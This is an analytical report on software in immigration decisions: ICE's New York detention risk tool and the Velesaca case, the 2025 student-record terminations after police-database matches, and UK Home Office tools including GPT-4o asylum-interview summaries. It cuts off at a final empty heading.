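These counts include people whom the law required ICE to detain, about a third of the office's cases over the whole period. Still, the share of people who got either bond or release fell from 40 per cent in 2014 to 8 per cent in 2015, two years before the tool lost its release option. By 2018 it was about 1 per cent.

Hausman's declaration treats all the time before 6 June 2017 as one period, in which 16 per cent of people were released and 13 per cent had a bond set. It compares this with the period afterwards, when under 2 per cent were released. The figures are accurate, but most of the fall had already happened by 2016. The missing bond option also can't be blamed for all of the drop in 2015, because ICE changed the scoring and its arrest priorities at about that time.

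### Why officers rarely overrode a detention recommendation

In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) found that before June 2017 officers rejected the tool's release recommendations well over half the time but almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. He contrasts this with criminal courts that use similar tools, giving one example in which judges overrode 12 per cent of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations.

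Automation bias does not explain this very well, because an officer who simply trusted the computer would also follow it when it recommended release. Hausman suggests the difference may be that judges are independent, whereas ICE officers answer to their supervisors. An officer who wanted to release someone against the tool's advice had to give a written reason, and a supervisor could then reverse the decision.

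ICE's original training materials for the tool gave supervisors another reason to detain, by telling them to override recommendations that conflicted with their local office's policy on detention and bond. The ratings could also mislead supervisors, who would not necessarily know that after 2015 a "high" flight risk might mean only that the person had arrived recently. ICE did not show the tool's results to detainees, their lawyers, or the immigration judges who reviewed the agency's decisions. Evans and Koulish argue that officers therefore had little to fear from a mistake, at least from a mistaken detention.

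ICE also judged the tool by how often staff disagreed with it. If officers kept detaining people whom the tool rated low-risk, the agency could reduce the disagreement by giving such people higher ratings. *The Human Factor*, a statistical study of these revisions, found that the scoring became more punitive after versions in which staff had disagreed with low-risk ratings much more often than with high-risk ones. Such revisions would be reasonable if the officers' judgement were better than the tool's, but override rates only measure agreement. To find out whose judgement was better, ICE would have needed to track how many people absconded or committed crimes after release.

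### Whether the software caused the policy or recorded it

In New York, officers began to detain more low-risk people before the software changed. Koulish and Evans tracked overrides month by month, using 33,413 cases from 2013 to 2019. In February 2017, the new Trump administration told officers to stop treating people differently according to enforcement priority. Supervisors were then overriding about 15 per cent of the tool's recommendations for people with a low danger rating. By May they were overriding almost 40 per cent. The rate fell quickly in June, once the tool no longer recommended release.

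Figures in Hausman's declaration allow a rough check of this account. In 2017 the tool recommended release for 148 people who rated low on both scales, all of them by 5 June. Over the whole year, the New York office released only 33 people with those ratings and set bond for three. At least 112 of the 148, or 76 per cent, therefore stayed in detention despite the tool's recommendation. The same calculation for 2016 gives at least 35 of 82, or 43 per cent.

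Koulish and Evans conclude that ICE rewrote the tool because officers dissented from its recommendations. They have good evidence that the dissent came first, and their explanation is plausible because ICE tended to treat overrides as a defect. But the order of events does not prove the cause. The February instructions could have led to both the overrides and the rewrite, and ICE might have removed the release option even if every officer had followed the old recommendations.

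Hausman's 2025 article tests whether the rewrite itself had an effect. It uses a regression discontinuity in time, which compares decisions made shortly before and shortly after a change. Officers' attitudes and the mix of people arrested usually change over weeks or months, so a sudden shift on the day of a software update is more likely to come from the update. Hausman found such a shift on 5 June 2017, when the chance of release, with or without bond, fell from around 10 per cent to around 5 per cent.

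The release rate halved when the software changed, which suggests that the software was not merely recording what officers were already doing. The new version recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases, but officers became only slightly more willing to override it. Supervisors partly offset that increase by overruling officers' release decisions more often than before.

The method behind the estimate cannot separate the update from anything else that happened at the same moment, such as an instruction from headquarters. The update also changed several things at once. It removed the release recommendation, altered the flight-risk scores and sent about two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors, and Hausman says he cannot measure how much the scores mattered relative to the recommendations. The halving may not apply to New York, where fewer than 6 per cent of people got bond or release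 in 2016, well below the estimate's starting rate of 10 per cent.

The treatment of New York's lowest-risk detainees suggests that the office's own practice mattered a great deal. The tool still referred some cases to a supervisor, including most of those it would once have recommended for release, although *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, a case page by the New York Civil Liberties Union, claims that it now recommends detention for everyone. In 2018, 163 people in New York rated low on both scales. The tool recommended detention for 19 of them and referred the other 144 to a supervisor. ICE released five. Even if all five came from the referred group, supervisors detained 139 of the 144 people for whom the tool had not recommended detention.

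The office had used the same discretion very differently in 2013, when ICE released 960 people in New York although the tool recommended release for only 61. The people arrested in 2018 were a different sort of group, so the two years are not a controlled comparison. Still, the office could have released low-risk people without a recommendation from the tool.

The best reading of the two studies is that the policy came first and the software then extended it. Before June 2017, an officer who wanted to detain someone the tool had recommended for release had to record a disagreement and explain it. After that, the tool no longer recommended release, so officers could detain people without this step. The override rate also fell, and a manager looking only at that number could have concluded that the tool had become more accurate.

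### Velesaca v. Decker

The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) obtained the New York data through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. In February 2020 the NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a public-defence organisation, filed a class action on behalf of people ICE's New York office was detaining without bond. They alleged that the office had adopted an unannounced "No-Release Policy" in mid-2017. They had to challenge a policy because federal law bars courts from reviewing ICE's discretionary custody decisions in individual cases.

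ICE denied that the policy existed. According to Judge Alvin Hellerstein's 2020 opinion, which the legal database Counsel Stack lists as *Velesaca v. Wolf*, the agency said that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved someone with a criminal conviction or pending charges. A deputy director said officers had considered each person individually and refused release in most cases. This could explain a high overall detention rate, but it does much less to explain why nearly everyone rated low for both danger and flight risk also stayed in custody.

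The cases of the two named plaintiffs show why a detention rate cannot establish whether a particular person should have been detained. Jose Velesaca had two convictions for drunk driving. An immigration judge refused him bond in March 2020, and a careful officer might also have refused to release him. Abraham Uzategui Navarro had overstayed a visitor's visa and faced a charge of petty theft. ICE detained him on 18 February 2020, and more than a month later he had not yet had a bond hearing. According to the complaint, immigration judges granted bond to about 40 per cent of the people who had a hearing. If that is right, many people waited weeks or months in jail for a decision that an officer could have made in the first two days.

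Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction on 31 March 2020, after a hearing that was expedited because of the danger of Covid-19 in detention. He found that a no-release policy probably existed, which requires less proof than a finding after trial. The injunction required ICE to consider release or bond in every case that the law covered. The Bronx Defenders, who were lawyers for one side, say in their press release *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* that ICE then defied the injunction and that they went back to court to enforce it.

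The parties settled in March 2022 without admission of wrongdoing. The *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022) required the New York office, for three years, to make an individual decision about each covered person, normally within 48 hours. Officers would record their main reasons on a worksheet, consider disabilities, and, when setting a bond, consider what the person could afford. ICE would send the plaintiffs' lawyers the worksheets every month and data every quarter on the tool's scores and recommendations and whether officers and supervisors had agreed with them.

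The settlement did not change the tool. ICE agreed only to remind officers that the software could not recommend release, with or without bond, that both options were "always available", and that the tool was "not the final decisionmaker". ICE kept the right to change the program, and the agreement guaranteed nobody a particular outcome. An officer could complete every worksheet, choose detention each time and still claim to have considered each person.

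In March 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the court to enforce the agreement. They reported that the New York office had released one person and offered no one bond between January 2024 and February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, a database of immigration measures. That is a detention rate of 99.8 per cent, which implies roughly 500 decisions. The database lists the matter as a change in practice under Trump, but Biden was president for all but the last six weeks of the period.

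Hellerstein ruled for the plaintiffs on 7 August 2025. Newsday quotes his conclusion that the office had not changed its practices "in any measurable way" since the settlement. He found that between March 2022 and February 2025, 0.8 per cent of cases had ended in release and 0.4 per cent in a bond. The total of 1.2 per cent was slightly less than the share who got release or bond between June 2017 and September 2019, the period on which he had based the injunction.

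The judge ordered ICE to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended the monitoring by a day for every day ICE remained in breach. Anne Venhuizen of The Bronx Defenders told the local news site City Limits that it was unclear what compliance would look like. The settlement does not set a release rate for ICE to reach, so the lawyers have to judge from worksheets and statistics whether an officer who chose detention had considered any alternative.

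## US student records terminated after a database match

In March 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began checking almost 1.3 million foreign students against a national police database. By early May it had terminated thousands of their immigration records. Nearly all the matches it acted on identified the right person, but the police file often contained no legal grounds for ending the student's right to stay in the country.

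### What the two databases record

The Student and Exchange Visitor Information System, or SEVIS, is the federal register of foreign students. Universities use it to report each student's enrolment, field of study and graduation date, and any discipline that follows a criminal conviction. An ICE office, the Student and Exchange Visitor Program, runs the register and looks for people who have broken the terms of their stay.

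These students hold F-1 status, which lets them stay while they study full-time or do approved practical training after graduating. Status is different from a visa, which lets a student enter the country. A visa can expire while the student is still lawfully enrolled, so an expired visa does not by itself show a violation.

Regulations set out the grounds on which a student can lose status early. One is a conviction for a violent crime that carries a possible sentence of more than a year, but a dismissed charge is not a ground. Other grounds include unauthorised work and giving false information to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The government can also end status for national-security, diplomatic or public-safety reasons if it publishes a notice.

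Besides people with convictions, the National Crime Information Center (NCIC) database includes people who were arrested but never prosecuted, people whose cases were dismissed, and missing persons. The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* also lists crime victims' dealings with the police. ICE could not tell from a match alone whether a student had lost status. That required someone to read the entry and compare it with the regulations.

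A search like this can match a student to somebody else's record, perhaps because they share a name. It can also find the student's own record when that record provides no legal ground for termination. Better name-matching reduces only the first kind of error. A student with a dismissed speeding case is correctly flagged if the flag means "has a police record", but is a false positive if it means "has failed to maintain status", which is what ICE went on to enter in the register.

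### From 1.3 million names to 6,400

Officials called the search the Student Criminal Alien Initiative. The fullest account of it comes from Andre Watson, then head of the national-security division at ICE's investigative arm, whom Judge Ana Reyes questioned in court on 29 April 2025. Watson said that the initiative was not in writing anywhere and that his staff had made up the name (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment*, 2025). Between 10 and 20 federal employees, helped by contractors, ran the students' names in batches over two to three weeks.

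| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Students checked against the NCIC database | Just under 1.3 million |
| Initial matches | Over 16,000 |
| Matches left after a first reduction | 13,900 |
| Names sent to the State Department | Over 6,400 |
| Valid visas that the State Department then revoked | Over 3,000 |

Watson said the number of matches fell because of checks that the person in the police record was the person in SEVIS, but he did not break the figures down. If every discarded match was false, about 60 per cent of the initial matches identified the wrong person, and ICE would have accused mostly the wrong people had it acted on the raw results. The false-positive rate would still have been below 1 per cent, since about 9,600 false matches would have come from almost 1.3 million names.

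The identity checks therefore helped a lot. After students began to sue, the government checked identities again and found 23 more false matches, or about one in 280 if the second check covered all 6,400 names.

The number of records ICE terminated is less certain. A government witness estimated that officials terminated about 5,500 between January and early May 2025, according to *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, a March 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Reason's *Trump's Mass Cancellation of Student Visas*, a critical article that quotes another judge's order at length, puts the figure at about 4,700. Either figure is a large increase from 2024, when the student office started only about six terminations, according to the same witness. The witness also said the office had historically reserved terminations for emergencies, such as a student threatening to kill a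 teacher.

### Fifteen minutes for 735 names

The hearing concerned Akshar Patel, an information-systems student who was about two weeks from graduating. Police in Texas had stopped him for speeding and cited him for reckless driving, but the case was dismissed. Reyes noted that Patel had disclosed the case to government agencies at least twice while applying to keep his status. Officials had seen no reason to revoke his status then.

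Emails from Patel's case show that officials ordered the terminations within a day. At 4:58 p.m. on 1 April, Watson sent the State Department a spreadsheet of 735 students, including Patel, for review and "any action deemed appropriate". The State Department replied at 3:35 p.m. the next day. It asked DHS how to prioritise revoking the visas of students who had valid ones, and asked it to terminate the SEVIS records of the rest because they had no visa to revoke. At 3:50 p.m. a division chief working under Watson told staff to terminate every student's record.

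According to the emails, the DHS official took fifteen minutes for 735 people, or about 1.2 seconds each, while the State Department took almost 23 hours. Judge Jeffrey White, who heard a group of cases in California, mistakenly attributed the fifteen minutes to the State Department in a passage quoted by Reason.

Watson testified that the State Department had told DHS to terminate both groups, and the government's lawyer agreed. But when Reyes went through the email with him, Watson could find no request to terminate the students with valid visas. At least for this batch, DHS seems to have added them itself.

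Patel was in the group without a visa. He had entered the country on a tourist visa and then lawfully changed to student status, so he had no student visa to expire or be revoked. In its email, the State Department gave the lack of a visa as the reason for terminating this group's records, but not having one did not indicate that Patel had broken any rule.

### Whether anyone reviewed individual cases

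Watson told Reyes that his staff had carried out a "case-by-case review", sorting the matches by the charge and how the case had ended. When she asked whether anyone had considered if Patel himself should stay in the United States, he replied that staff had checked each record "based on the criminal history". White, however, found from Watson's evidence that the only individual assessment was whether the person in the police database was also the person in SEVIS.

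The two accounts are mostly compatible. Somebody did collect the charges and outcomes, because they appear in the spreadsheets, but there is no sign that a favourable outcome took a student off the list. Watson said that every name he had sent to the State Department came back, and the division chief's instruction made no exceptions. AIP considers it unclear whether the review spared anyone. The gap between 6,400 referrals and 5,500 terminations could include some exceptions, but it could also consist of students whose records had already closed.

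Sometimes the staff did not even know how a student's criminal case had ended. Manoj Mashatti, a data engineer who had studied in Texas, was arrested in 2022 for driving while intoxicated. He took a plea that led to the dismissal of the charge, and his probation ended early. ICE terminated his SEVIS record without finding out the outcome. In *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026), Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted the government's explanation that the outcome was "unknown" when it matched Mashatti to the arrest record.

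The review was nominal, although officials at every stage had the authority to stop the process. They checked whether they had the right person, but nobody seems to have been responsible for checking whether that person's record met a legal ground for termination. The students could not point out the mistake because ICE did not warn them. Patel's lawyer, Brad Banias, represented about 125 students and knew of none who had received notice. Reyes suggested that ICE could have sent the names to universities and asked them to look into the matches before it terminated any records.

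### Mansi Reddy Bushireddy's dismissed charge

Mansi Reddy Bushireddy came from India in 2022 to study for a master's degree in computer science at the University of Texas at Arlington. In April 2023 police arrested her for shoplifting, and she faced a misdemeanour charge. The case was dismissed that August after she completed an awareness course and community service. She graduated in 2024 and stayed for practical training.

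On 4 April 2025 the student office changed Bushireddy's SEVIS record to "terminated". Her university told her the next day, in a letter that gave the reason as "OTHERWISE FAILING TO MAINTAIN STATUS" and added that a criminal-records check had identified her "and/or" that she had lost her visa. The letter did not mention shoplifting, so she had to guess which record ICE meant, and she could not tell whether she had lost her visa. The State Department revoked it only after ICE had terminated the SEVIS record.

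The spreadsheet that ICE used was much clearer than the letter. Bushireddy's entry listed a misdemeanour and noted, in capitals, that the charge had been "DISMISSED". Judge Sparkle Sooknanan compared this with the regulation on criminal conduct. Bushireddy had no conviction, shoplifting is not a crime of violence, and the offence did not carry more than a year in prison. She had not breached the regulation, and an official could have seen this from the spreadsheet alone.

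Sooknanan ruled in March 2026 that the termination was "arbitrary and capricious". US courts use this standard to set aside an agency's decision when the agency cannot rationally connect it to the facts. ICE's only record of its reasoning was a few emails and several pages of a redacted spreadsheet.

Bushireddy's case is easy. Mashatti's is harder, because drunk driving is dangerous and his dismissal followed a plea. An official might reasonably have wanted to know more before deciding that nothing needed to be done, but that was a reason to investigate, and ICE terminated his record instead. Leon, too, found the decision arbitrary and capricious.

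### A "red flag" or the loss of status

The government mainly argued that terminating a SEVIS record did not end a student's status. Its lawyer, Johnny Walker, told Reyes that Patel had been lawfully present throughout. He described the termination as an investigative red flag for universities and other agencies to follow up. In *Bushireddy*, the government argued that generally only an immigration judge or the US immigration-benefits agency could end a student's status.

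This differs from what the government had been telling students, though it may be a reasonable reading of the law. A DHS website said that anyone whose record was terminated for a status violation lost permission to work and had to apply for reinstatement or leave the country immediately. The State Department's manual calls SEVIS the "definitive record" of a student's status. Reason reports that in April 2025 the benefits agency relied on a terminated record when it told a student that it intended to refuse a work visa. Walker acknowledged that some universities stopped students from attending classes. Sooknanan asked why ICE would terminate so many records if doing so had no effect.

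Walker conceded that "failure to maintain status" was not necessarily the right description of Patel's case. He did not know who had entered it, and said it could have been a contractor or a junior employee. The officials who made the entries had to pick a reason from a drop-down menu. Walker stressed that he had no first-hand information, but guessed that they chose this one because it was a catch-all with a text box where ICE could mention the police record. If he was right, thousands of students were recorded as having broken the rules partly because of the form's layout, when their matches only called for further inquiry.

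### Lawsuits and restored records

By the end of April 2025 students had filed about 60 lawsuits, by Banias's estimate, some on behalf of dozens of people. Judges in many of these cases quickly issued temporary restraining orders, short emergency orders that protect someone while a case continues. On 25 April the government told White it was restoring records. According to AIP, it reactivated them in bulk, including those of students who had not sued.

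ICE later backdated each restoration to the day of the termination. But it said it could not delete the history, so a future official who opens Bushireddy's record will still see that ICE terminated it. White found that the disruption to students' work and study could not be undone, according to *Doe v. Trump*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the lead Californian case.

Judge White issued a nationwide injunction on 22 May 2025 and later narrowed it. The version in force from November covers everyone whose record ICE terminated in the campaign (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Modifying Preliminary Injunctions Following Limited Remand*, 2025). Officials may not arrest or detain these students while the cases continue unless they have important new information unrelated to the original termination. They also may not impose any other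 legal disadvantage because of the termination. If a student is still complying with the rules, officials need the court's approval to undo the restoration of the student's record for a reason outside the regulations.

The government then argued the remaining lawsuits were moot, meaning the courts had nothing left to decide. Leon wrote in July 2026 that courts had "nearly unanimously" rejected this argument. ICE had said only that it had no plans to terminate the same records again over the same police entries, which left it free to terminate them over something similar.

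Most of the final rulings came in 2026. Reyes ruled for Patel on 27 February, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Patel v. Lyons*. Sooknanan ruled for Bushireddy in March. She also barred the government from terminating Bushireddy's record for any reason not found in a statute or regulation. Leon ruled for Mashatti in July. Bloomberg Law's *Individual Employment Rights/Due Process (D.S.D.)* (2026) reports that a postdoctoral researcher with a dismissed drunk-driving charge and a traffic violation won a similar case in South Dakota.

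### The new policy and the revoked visas

On 26 April 2025, the day after it began restoring records, the government issued a new policy on terminating them. ICE may now terminate a record if there is evidence that the student has broken the terms of their status, or if ICE has confirmed that the State Department revoked the student's visa with immediate effect. Walker pointed out that the second ground could not apply to Patel, who had no visa to revoke.

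The policy also lets ICE indirectly terminate the SEVIS record of a student who has a visa. ICE can send the State Department a police record that would not itself justify ending the student's status, and the State Department can consider it and revoke the visa. ICE can then terminate the SEVIS record because of the revocation, and the policy directs it to start removal proceedings as well. A dismissed charge could lead to deportation proceedings without anyone claiming that it met the regulation on criminal conduct.

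Much therefore depends on how carefully the State Department examines what ICE sends. Watson did not know what analysis the department had done in 2025. Courts may not be able to find out either, because Sooknanan described visa revocations as beyond any court's review. But in a lawsuit by a group of university leaders, Judge Patti Saris in Boston held that courts could review the administration's actions and allowed most of the case to proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal* (2026). Her early-stage ruling did not settle whether the revocations were lawful.

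The State Department did not restore the visas it had revoked during the initiative. Students who lost their visas can continue their courses, but they need a new visa to return if they go home for a holiday or to see a sick relative. When a government lawyer told the court in Bushireddy's case that nobody was preventing her from going home, Sooknanan replied that the government was just telling her she couldn't come back.

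Visa revocations continued after the mass terminations stopped. In January 2026 the State Department said it had revoked 8,000 student visas during 2025, mostly because of what it called encounters with police for criminal activity. AIP notes that the department has not disclosed whether the later revocations are still based on simple database matches. As of March 2026, ICE had not resumed mass terminations of student records.

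### Students who left, and students in detention

There seems to be no official count of how many students left the country, or how many ICE detained or removed, because of the database search. Patel, Bushireddy and Mashatti lost their records for a time, but ICE did not deport any of them. Walker said that, based on the information ICE had, Patel was not subject to immediate detention or removal.

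These three had lawyers and obtained court orders within weeks. Others may have believed the notice and left before 25 April, and court files are much less likely to include them. Sooknanan similarly observed that only students who could afford to sue had been able to do so. Restoring a SEVIS record would not by itself allow a student to return if they had gone home and the State Department had revoked their visa.

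Immigration officers arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, in March 2025, and ICE terminated her SEVIS record too. She was the best-known student detained that spring, but she was not part of this group. When the dispute over her record came before Chief Judge Denise Casper in *Ozturk v. Hyde* (Casper, 2025), the government relied on Öztürk's revoked visa and the removal proceedings against her, not on a police-records match.

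### "Catch and Revoke"

The Migration Policy Institute, a research organisation, discusses the police-records search alongside the government's targeting of students on foreign-policy grounds. The two are easy to confuse because both led to revoked visas in the same months. In March 2025 the news site Axios reported, citing State Department officials, that the department was launching "Catch and Revoke", a programme that would use AI to search student visa holders' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas.

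Later that month, Secretary of State Marco Rubio confirmed that the department was revoking students' visas over their activism, and said the total might be more than 300. His statement does not confirm the reported use of AI, because officials could also have found the students through tip-offs or newspaper articles.

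## Home Office software in visa, asylum and removal decisions

The Home Office has used software to sort visa applications, to suggest which migrants officials should act against next, and to summarise asylum interviews. An official formally makes the decision in each case, but the software affects how suspiciously they approach an application, which file they open, or which parts of a 50-page interview they notice.

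### Visa applications rated red, amber or green

According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the "streaming" tool rated each visa application's risk as red, amber or green, based partly on nationality. Officers still decided each application, but examined red ones more closely than green ones.

Ratings like these can seem accurate because they affect how closely officers read applications. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, one rated red and the other green, and 100 applications in each group have a weakness that justifies refusal. Officers read the red group closely and find all 100, but they read the green group quickly and find 40. The Home Office therefore refuses 10 per cent of the red group and 4 per cent of the green group. If those refusals count towards the next ratings, the red-rated country looks two and a half times as risky, although both groups had the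 same number of weak applications.

Every refusal in this example is correct, but the outcome is unfair because officers approved 60 equally weak applications from the second country. If a red rating also makes officers more sceptical, they may refuse good applications, and those mistakes also count as evidence of risk. An officer looking at one file can't see the distortion, which only appears when someone compares the two countries.

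The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, alleged that past refusals fed into the ratings in this way and challenged the tool in court as racially discriminatory. The Home Office stopped using it in August 2020, before a hearing, so no court ruled on whether the ratings were lawful. The department promised a redesign but did not accept the allegations.

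The same doubt about historical data applies to a Home Office tool that sorts engaged couples into "pass" and "fail" to decide whose marriage to investigate as a sham. CHRGJ's *Experimental automation in the UK immigration system*, an article by the lawyers Joe Tomlinson and Jack Maxwell, reports that the department derived the tool's eight secret criteria from past cases. The department's own analysis found that Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian and Albanian people, among others, failed more often. Real rates of sham marriage may differ between nationalities, but past investigations are poor evidence of that if officers investigated some nationalities more than others.

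### Recommendations for enforcement

Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) searches Home Office records for people whose cases officials could act on, and recommends what to consider next. It has operated since 2019–20, and the Home Office was using it for removal action among about 41,000 asylum seekers, according to Eastern Eye (2024), drawing on Guardian reporting. The campaign group Privacy International received documents about the tool after a year of freedom-of-information requests, according to its *Automating the hostile environment*. The inputs include biometric data, ethnicity, health markers and criminal convictions, according to a copy of the Guardian's report in Asian Lite (2024).

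The Home Office described the method to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which recounts it in its *Decision notice* (2024). Staff write "business rules" that include or exclude people who meet certain conditions. The program applies them to the widest possible pool of records and returns the results in order of priority. A hypothetical rule might select everyone whose appeal has failed and who has no recorded barrier to removal. It would wrongly select someone whose new asylum claim is not yet in the database, and an official would have to look further to find the claim.

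The official can accept or reject the recommendation, but rejecting it takes more work. According to the Guardian's report on the training documents, as relayed by the Electronic Immigration Network, officials who reject a recommendation must write an explanation and tick boxes for their reasons, but they need no explanation to accept one. Privacy International fears that this will lead staff to rubber-stamp the recommendations. US immigration officers also had to do more work to disagree with their detention tool, though they faced other pressures to agree with it too.

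The Home Office told the ICO that it sets no targets for accepting IPIC's recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. An accepted recommendation takes effect only after an official also enters the action in the main casework system. The department said it does not use IPIC to grant or refuse applications, set bail or impose removal directions, the formal orders for a person's departure. The tool only suggests which case to work on next. It is not trained on past cases, so past refusals do not automatically change its rules.

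The ICO accepted this account and agreed that IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool. But the dispute was about whether the Home Office could redact documents, and the ICO relied on the department's explanations and user guides. It did not observe officials at work or count how often they disagreed with the tool. In August 2025 Privacy International formally complained to the ICO that migrants appeared to be subject to automated decisions without adequate human review (*PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*).

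The Home Office's description may understate how much the order in which officials take up cases matters. When it defended the redactions, the department argued that people who knew the rules could make themselves "extremely low priority" and so escape enforcement. By the same reasoning, a person with a high priority is more likely to face it. A wrong recommendation is not enough to get someone removed, but it can lead officials to start the process against a person they would otherwise have left alone.

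### The asylum pilots

The newest tools generate text. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises asylum interview transcripts. Asylum Policy Search answers caseworkers' questions by finding and summarising the Home Office's country information, which officials use to judge whether a person would be safe if returned. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by Open Rights Group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions.

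The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared staff who had each tool with staff who did not.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Staff with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Staff without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
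| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes saved were 32 per cent of the time spent reviewing a transcript, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Staff logged their own cases, and the Home Office chose offices because they were available rather than because they were representative.

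Reviewers then checked the quality of a sample of decisions, and similar proportions passed in each group. For the interview summaries, this finding has a serious limitation, because technical specialists had read every summary before any caseworker saw it and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore did not test how inaccurate or incomplete summaries affect caseworkers' decisions.

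Only 26 people answered the survey after the first phase. Of these, 77 per cent said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23 per cent, or about six people, were not fully confident in it. The summaries gave no references to the transcript, a deliberate choice to keep the pilot technically simple, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source.

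### Checks after the rollout

All asylum decision-makers had the policy search tool from July 2025 and the summary tool from April 2026. Home Office specialists checked 203 interview summaries between April and July 2026, and 22 per cent failed, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Specialists rechecked 56 of them and failed 30, or 15 per cent of the original sample.

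The live error rate may be higher than the 9 per cent in the pilot, as Open Rights Group concludes, but the two tests were different. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. The newer marking form has five criteria, according to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes the department's replies to information requests. A summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores badly for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the most important facts are missing, but a low relevance score cannot fail a summary. The live failure rate is higher than the pilot's figure, but it could therefore still be too low as a measure of missing information.

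Open Rights Group also reports that specialists checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated from April to July. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it generated, so this percentage comes from dividing the 203 checked summaries by an estimated 70,000 cases over four months. The tool became operational only on 27 April, according to *Asylum*, a parliamentary answer by Norris (2026), the minister then responsible. Three months of cases at the same rate would make the share about 0.4 per cent, and it would be higher still if many of those cases had no summary.

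A sample of 203 is still large enough to give a rough error rate. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, and the 15 per cent that failed twice were the truly bad ones, the true rate is probably between 10 and 20 per cent. More seriously, for nearly every claimant, only the caseworker could have noticed a bad summary. Caseworkers can report problems to a dedicated inbox, but it received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. If the failure rate was anywhere near 15 per cent, caseworkers either missed most of the bad summaries or did not report them.

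The Home Office checks the policy search tool even less. It has no routine quality control for the text the tool generates, and Anna Turley, who succeeded Alex Norris as minister, confirmed in August that testing had stopped.

### How an omission can decide a case

In a hypothetical case, a woman tells her interviewer that she fled a violent husband whose brother commands the local police. The summary of her interview describes the violence accurately but omits the brother. Weeks later, a caseworker reads the summary and searches the transcript for details of each point in the summary. The caseworker then uses the policy search tool to check whether police in her country protect women from domestic violence. The tool returns the correct answer, that they generally do, and the caseworker refuses the claim on the grounds that she could have gone to the police.

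Both generated texts are accurate in what they include, but they omit a fact that would have changed the question to ask. The caseworker had the full transcript and the authority to grant asylum. Checking a summary's claims against the transcript can reveal an invented fact, but not an omission. To catch an omission, a reader has to read the whole transcript as if there were no summary.

The policy search can make this worse because the country notes it summarises are already summaries. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) calls the tool's output "summaries of summaries" and warns that people with unusual claims may suffer most. The woman's claim is unusual only because of the brother.

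The claimant is the person most likely to know what is missing, but she cannot see the summary. Illingworth notes that she can correct the interview transcript. Turley has acknowledged that asylum seekers "are not specifically told AI has been used". She may realise from the refusal letter that nobody considered the brother, and a judge could correct that on appeal. But neither she nor the judge could tell from the letter whether the summary had left him out or the caseworker had overlooked him.

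A legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned in March 2026 raises the same problem. It warns that a decision-maker in this position may have failed to take material evidence into account and argues that applicants should see the AI-generated material, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. It concludes that the Home Office's failure to follow the government's own guidance on AI is likely to be unlawful. This is the view of lawyers instructed by a critic of the tools, not a court's finding.

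### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office mainly responds that neither tool can decide a claim. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, and that regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document. In another answer, copied in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the department said it had agreed its evaluation methods with the Cabinet Office. It does not plan an independent audit because it considers the tools to be still at an early stage.

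Caseworkers can catch an omission if they follow the rule to read everything. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes were saved on reviewing the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read it instead of the transcript. This objection is too strong, because people who return to a case after a few weeks may read the transcript faster with an outline, and some participants in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. But the evaluation gives no measure of how much of the transcript they read. None of the 11 people interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decision. This is weak evidence about omissions, because people who never noticed a missing fact could hardly know that its absence had affected their decision.

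The tools should also be compared with caseworkers' earlier performance. The National Audit Office found "significant or fail errors" in 42 per cent of sampled asylum decisions in the year to May 2025, according to AIDA's *Regular procedure*, part of a database on European asylum systems. That was before the general rollout of either tool. Even if some summaries are faulty, a summary might help a tired caseworker notice something they would otherwise miss. But the Home Office is relying on these same caseworkers to catch the tools' mistakes.

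The promised gains in speed have not appeared in the overall figures. Open Rights Group calculates that since April 2026 the Home Office has made about 42 per cent fewer initial asylum decisions per month, on average, than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision has been 29 per cent longer. Staffing, policy or the mix of claims could explain this, so the tools did not necessarily cause the slowdown. The group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and pay for an independent audit of their accuracy in live use.

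### Whether anyone has traced a wrongful decision to the tools

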